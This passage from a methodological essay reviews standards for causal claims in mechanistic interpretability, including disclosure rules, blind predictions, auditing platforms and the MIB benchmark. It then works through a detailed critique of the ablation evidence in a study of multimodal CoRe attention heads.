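One of Joshi and colleagues' coding rules is too strict for many ablation studies. They count "necessary" as an overstatement because they define necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input. A team that uses the word to mean only that a stated intervention lowers the average score isn't overstating its result.

### The five-part disclosure rule

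Lin and Liu want authors of causal claims to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or name a finding that would count against it.
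5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The rule would have required MINER, the study of "modality-specific neurons", to state an assumption such as "silencing the audio neurons leaves text intact". Writing this down would probably have made it clear that the main experiments could not test it.

It would be less effective at catching an assumption that is stated but false. The fourth requirement lets authors name a finding that would refute their claim without checking for that finding.

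### Blind predictions and outside checks

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, set the threshold for success before generating the test data, and check the prediction on models they have not examined. They then intervene at several doses, with controls. Finally, they test whether the claim holds under new conditions without readjusting any settings.

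Bugaud searched small recurrent networks for dimensions of their internal state that stay constant whatever the input. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed thresholds set in advance. Some of those 13 might have seemed well supported if Bugaud had chosen the thresholds after seeing the results.

For a multimodal model, a team could predict that ablating twenty chosen heads will lower the score on a new image benchmark by at least 8 points and the score on a text benchmark by no more than 2. Committing to this prediction in advance would prevent the search over masks that inflated MINER's headline drops. The requirement for fresh models is harder to meet. Bugaud tested a prediction on 300 new networks, but hardly anyone could train 300 vision-language models for one experiment, so a team would have to use new benchmarks and a handful of existing models. A prediction can also come true for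 the wrong reason. For example, the chosen heads might help the model produce long answers, which only the image benchmark requires.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, put more trust in outside checks. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms of individual claims, and would gradually turn the lessons into guidelines.

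An example audit examines an invented study of a model that labels descriptions of heart attack symptoms as urgent. The study measures success by the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with "non urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

Suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non urgent" a probability of 30% each and all other words a combined 40%. If restoring a component moves 30 points from the other words to the two labels equally, both labels rise to 45% and remain equally likely. Conversely, ablating a component may lower the probability of the correct letter only because the model has stopped answering with letters.

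Lan and colleagues also built a scorecard in which a language model checks whether a written explanation provides evidence on ten points. Their example, a small circuit in a text model, passed eight and failed the other two, stability across random seeds and ties between equally good components. The language model reads only the explanation, so a well-written account of a poor experiment could pass. Lan and colleagues warn against treating any checklist as proof.

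### What the existing benchmark covers

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding important components. The benchmark has four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and school science questions. It uses four language models and a fifth model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

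One part of the benchmark tests whether a method finds the components that a task depends on. It measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combines the results:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that the method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the connections, and $f$ is its faithfulness, the measure that Nikankin and colleagues used. Covering many sizes prevents researchers from reporting only the size with the best result. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the questions. The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the features that carry a particular concept. On this part, features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts, did no better than plain neurons.

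The benchmark would show whether a selection method works at only one circuit size or does worse than existing methods. But it includes no images or sound, and its circuit scores measure performance on one task at a time, so a method could score well by finding components that every task needs. A method's good ranking also doesn't validate a particular claim based on it.

### The assumptions behind a drop on an image benchmark

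None of these standards lists the assumptions behind an ablation in a multimodal model. To get from a lower image score to the claim that some components process specifically visual information, a study needs at least the following:

| Assumption | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The drop does not come from chance or from the search for components | It disappears on new questions |
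| Other components of the same kind matter less | Random sets of the same number, type and layer cause similar drops |
| The benchmark requires the images | The intact model scores almost as well without them |
| The harm comes from missing information, not from the disturbance that the ablation causes | Most of the drop disappears when the replacement is an average instead of zero |
| The ablated model can still do everything else that the benchmark demands | Unreadable answers account for the drop, or the model does as badly on the same questions in text form |
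| The image benchmark is not just more fragile than the text benchmark | Ablating components chosen for text also lowers the image score more than the text score |
| The components carry something from the image | Swapping in their outputs from a picture with a different answer does not change the answer |
| What they carry is specific to images | The model needs the same components for the same content in speech or text |

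The first two are enough for the claim that the components matter for this benchmark, provided the authors name the ablation they used.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a biological example of the disturbance problem. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, but birds with a permanent lesion there recover. Sudden silencing disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so it exaggerates how much singing depends on the region itself. Ablating a model is always like sudden silencing, because the model has no time to adjust apart from self-repair within a run.

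Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a component performs, then predicting what removing it should and shouldn't change. For a head that supposedly fetches information from a picture, the team would predict errors about that picture in otherwise normal sentences.

### CoRe Heads, step by step

*Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small group of attention heads, called context-aware retrieval (CoRe) heads, as "causally indispensable" for complex vision-language tasks. The study has more controls than many similar studies, so it is a good test of how far such controls can support a claim.

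**Selection.** Each head's score is the average attention that the words of the question pay to the part of the input that contains the evidence:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{x \in q}\;\sum_{y \in V^*} A^{(h)}_{x \to y}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $V^*$ is the set of tokens for the relevant object, video segment or page, and $A^{(h)}_{x \to y}$ is the attention from token $x$ to token $y$ in head $h$. This is better than adding up attention to the whole image, because a head with evenly spread attention gets a low score when the relevant region is small.

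Sun and colleagues ranked heads on four datasets of photographs, videos and documents. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the rankings correlated at 0.79 to 0.92, and about 30 heads were in the top 5% on all four, so the selection doesn't depend on one dataset. The ranking also doesn't use the model's answers, which limits how much choosing heads this way can inflate the benchmark drop, although they don't describe using separate questions to select heads and test the ablation.

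**Result.** They masked 5, 10, 20 or 30 heads and measured accuracy on MMLongBench, a benchmark of long inputs with many images, such as documents:

| Top-ranked heads masked | Qwen3-VL-4B | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.3 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| 30 | below 7 | below 7 |

Masking the same number of random heads lowered the score less, and masking the lowest-ranked heads lowered it least. The study used two models, four doses and two kinds of control, so its results are good evidence that these heads matter for this benchmark. The 18.3-point drop from masking five heads in Qwen3-VL-4B is probably too large to be explained by noise between questions.

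The random control could be stricter. Most CoRe heads in this model are in layers 13 to 24, but the researchers do not report whether the random heads came from the same layers or how many random sets they drew. If heads in the middle layers generally matter more, some of the difference between ablating CoRe heads and ablating random heads comes from their layers.

**Intervention.** The masking doesn't remove a head's output. It sets the head's attention scores to zero before the model converts them into weights, which makes all the weights equal. The head then passes on the average content of the whole input:

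$$\text{output}_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the content that the head reads from token $j$.

Masking changes some heads far more than others. Suppose the evidence page takes up 1,000 of 20,000 tokens. A head that gave the page 60% of its attention now gives it 5%, the page's share of the tokens. A head that already spread its attention almost evenly hardly changes, so masking it would do little harm even if the model needed it. Sun and colleagues describe the attention of low-ranked heads as diffuse, so the comparison may be between a strong disturbance and a weak one. The random control has the same problem to the extent that random heads are also diffuse.

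The published pseudocode may have another problem, because it equalizes the scores after applying the rule that stops tokens from attending to later ones. This order would cancel the rule for the masked heads. If the actual code does the same, these heads mix in content from later in the prompt, which could not happen in the intact model.

**Selectivity.** The study reports no results on a text-only task or without the images, and no count of unreadable answers. Accuracy below 7 could mean that the models couldn't find the evidence or that they stopped giving sensible answers. Even if they only lost the ability to find evidence, the heads may also find evidence in text. Sun and colleagues adapted their score from a method for text models, and the retrieval heads that Wang and colleagues studied were mostly shared between modalities.

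In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let a few top-ranked heads attend to the whole prompt while the model processed it, and limited all other heads to the first few tokens and nearby ones. With 1.7% of heads unrestricted, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.8 on a long-video benchmark, compared with 65.8 normally, and processed the prompt 2.3 times as fast. This is close to a keep-only test, but it doesn't show that the choice of heads mattered, because there is no comparison with equally many random heads left unrestricted, or with the score without the video.

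The controls support the weakest of the four claims, that these heads matter for this benchmark when tested with a masking method that makes their attention uniform. They do not support the claim that the heads matter more for images than for text. The attention scores make it plausible that the heads fetch visual content, but no experiment tests what information they carry or provides evidence about how the model represents images.

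Repeating the test with text would add the most evidence for the least computation. The researchers could take questions whose evidence is printed on the page, replace the page images with transcripts, and add enough other text to keep the prompts equally long. Each model would need three passes, one with the model intact, one with its top five heads masked, and one with five random heads from the same layers masked. The original experiment took at least 26 passes, so the six extra passes for the two models would increase the total by less than a quarter.

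If accuracy fell on the images but not on the transcripts, that would be initial evidence that the heads are selective for images. If it fell equally on both, either the heads do general retrieval or the masking damaged the model more broadly. A few short text questions would help tell these apart, as would counting unreadable answers in the saved outputs, which requires no new runs.

After that, the researchers could compare blocking the same heads from attending to the evidence page with blocking them from attending to another page of the same length, as Kadir and Sonntag did with photographs. This would test whether the heads carry content from the relevant page, and it would largely avoid the problem of one ablation disturbing the model more than the other.

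### Minimum evidence and its cost

The last column of this table assumes 400 questions per benchmark, ten random sets of heads and, for the third claim, 200 matched pairs of pictures:

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| These heads matter for this benchmark | A drop on new questions that clearly exceeds the drops from matched random sets | 4,800 |
| They matter more for images than for text | The same ablations on a comparable text benchmark, a rival set of heads chosen for text, and an interval for the difference between the drops | 10,400 |
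| They process images | Swapping their outputs between matched pictures changes the answer as predicted, and a control swap that keeps the content the same does not | 1,600 |
| They show how the model represents images | Separate tests of where the information is, what it is, what form it takes and whether the model uses it | No fixed number |

The number of runs these standards require is a weak argument that they are too demanding for exploratory work. Ablating 1,024 heads one at a time on 400 questions takes about 410,000 runs, so the 10,400 runs for the second claim would add less than 3% to that search. A team that ranks heads by attention would need more runs for the controls than for the search, but the total would still be small.

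The objection is stronger for claims about representation, because testing them may require new matched pictures, trained probes and months of work. Fixing every prediction in advance also works poorly for exploratory research, where researchers often find their hypothesis by looking at the data. They can still set aside some questions to test that hypothesis later.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on one test carries over to other settings only if the evidence rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They are replying to researchers who consider practical success enough. This requirement matters more for a claim about mechanism than for an engineering result. Processing long prompts faster is useful whatever the attention heads represent, as long as accuracy holds up on the inputs users care about.

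Lin and Liu would exempt papers that avoid causal language, and they concede that a compulsory section on assumptions could turn into boilerplate. The exemption mostly answers the objection that strong evidence takes too many resources to gather, because a team without those resources can make a weaker claim. Without running another experiment, Sun and colleagues could have reported all their masking results as showing that accuracy on long documents falls much further when they mask these heads than when they mask random ones.
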